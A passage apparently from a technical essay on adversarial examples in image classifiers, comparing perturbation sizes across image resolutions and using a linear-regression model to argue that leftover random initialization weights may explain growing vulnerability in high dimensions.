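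| Images and network | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | l2 length, 64 × 64 | l2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ResNet-50 | 0.0000135 | 0.00000172 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated, EfficientNet | 0.00000636 | 0.000000758 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| AI-generated, ResNet-50 | 0.00000693 | 0.0000000526 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

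In the first three rows, attacking the larger images takes a smaller change per pixel but a larger l2 perturbation. In the last row, both are smaller. If the l2 gradient norm stayed constant, as at initialization, and the gap between class scores did too, the required l2 perturbation would also stay constant. In a linear classifier that splits its weights among copied pixels, the required change per pixel would stay constant instead. The first three rows fall between these two cases.

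The study used only l2 attacks and did not measure gradients, so it can't test whether l-infinity attacks gain more from added inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do weaken a competing explanation, based on theorems that prove adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images. They estimated that real image classes occupy a share of that space that shrinks at least exponentially with dimension, so the best-known of these theorems gives no meaningful guarantee for real images. They do not identify the cause of the growing vulnerability.

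### Is the gradient a random projection?

A dense gradient supports the part of the explanation that derives the advantage of l-infinity attacks from the norm ratio. But a network's gradient is already dense before training, so its density is not evidence that training produced the gradient by projecting some true set of weights onto a random subspace, as the minimum-norm rule does.

Linear regression can show the same effect. Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution β̂ when the weights start at zero. If they start at w₀ instead, the part of w₀ outside the row space never changes, and the result is

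β̂ + (I − Φ)w₀

where Φ is the projection onto the row space and I is the identity matrix. When m is much larger than n, almost all of w₀ survives. The next table uses the earlier set-up with isotropic features, n = 100 and r = σ = 1. The random starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1/m.

| Features m | l2 norm, zero start | l1 norm, zero start | l2 norm, random start | l1 norm, random start |
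|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 1.15 | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 1.05 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 1.00 | 80 |

Both models fit the training data exactly and have dense weights. But with random initialization, the l2 norm of the weights settles near 1 and their l1 norm grows as √m, as in the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

This could also explain their result on enlarged images. Weights that add up to zero across the copies of a pixel have no effect on any unaltered image, so removing them would not improve the ordinary training loss. An attacker can still exploit them by changing each copy separately.

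Leftover starting weights are probably not the whole explanation for neural networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew as √m. A linear model has the same gradient on both sets, so it cannot reproduce this gap.
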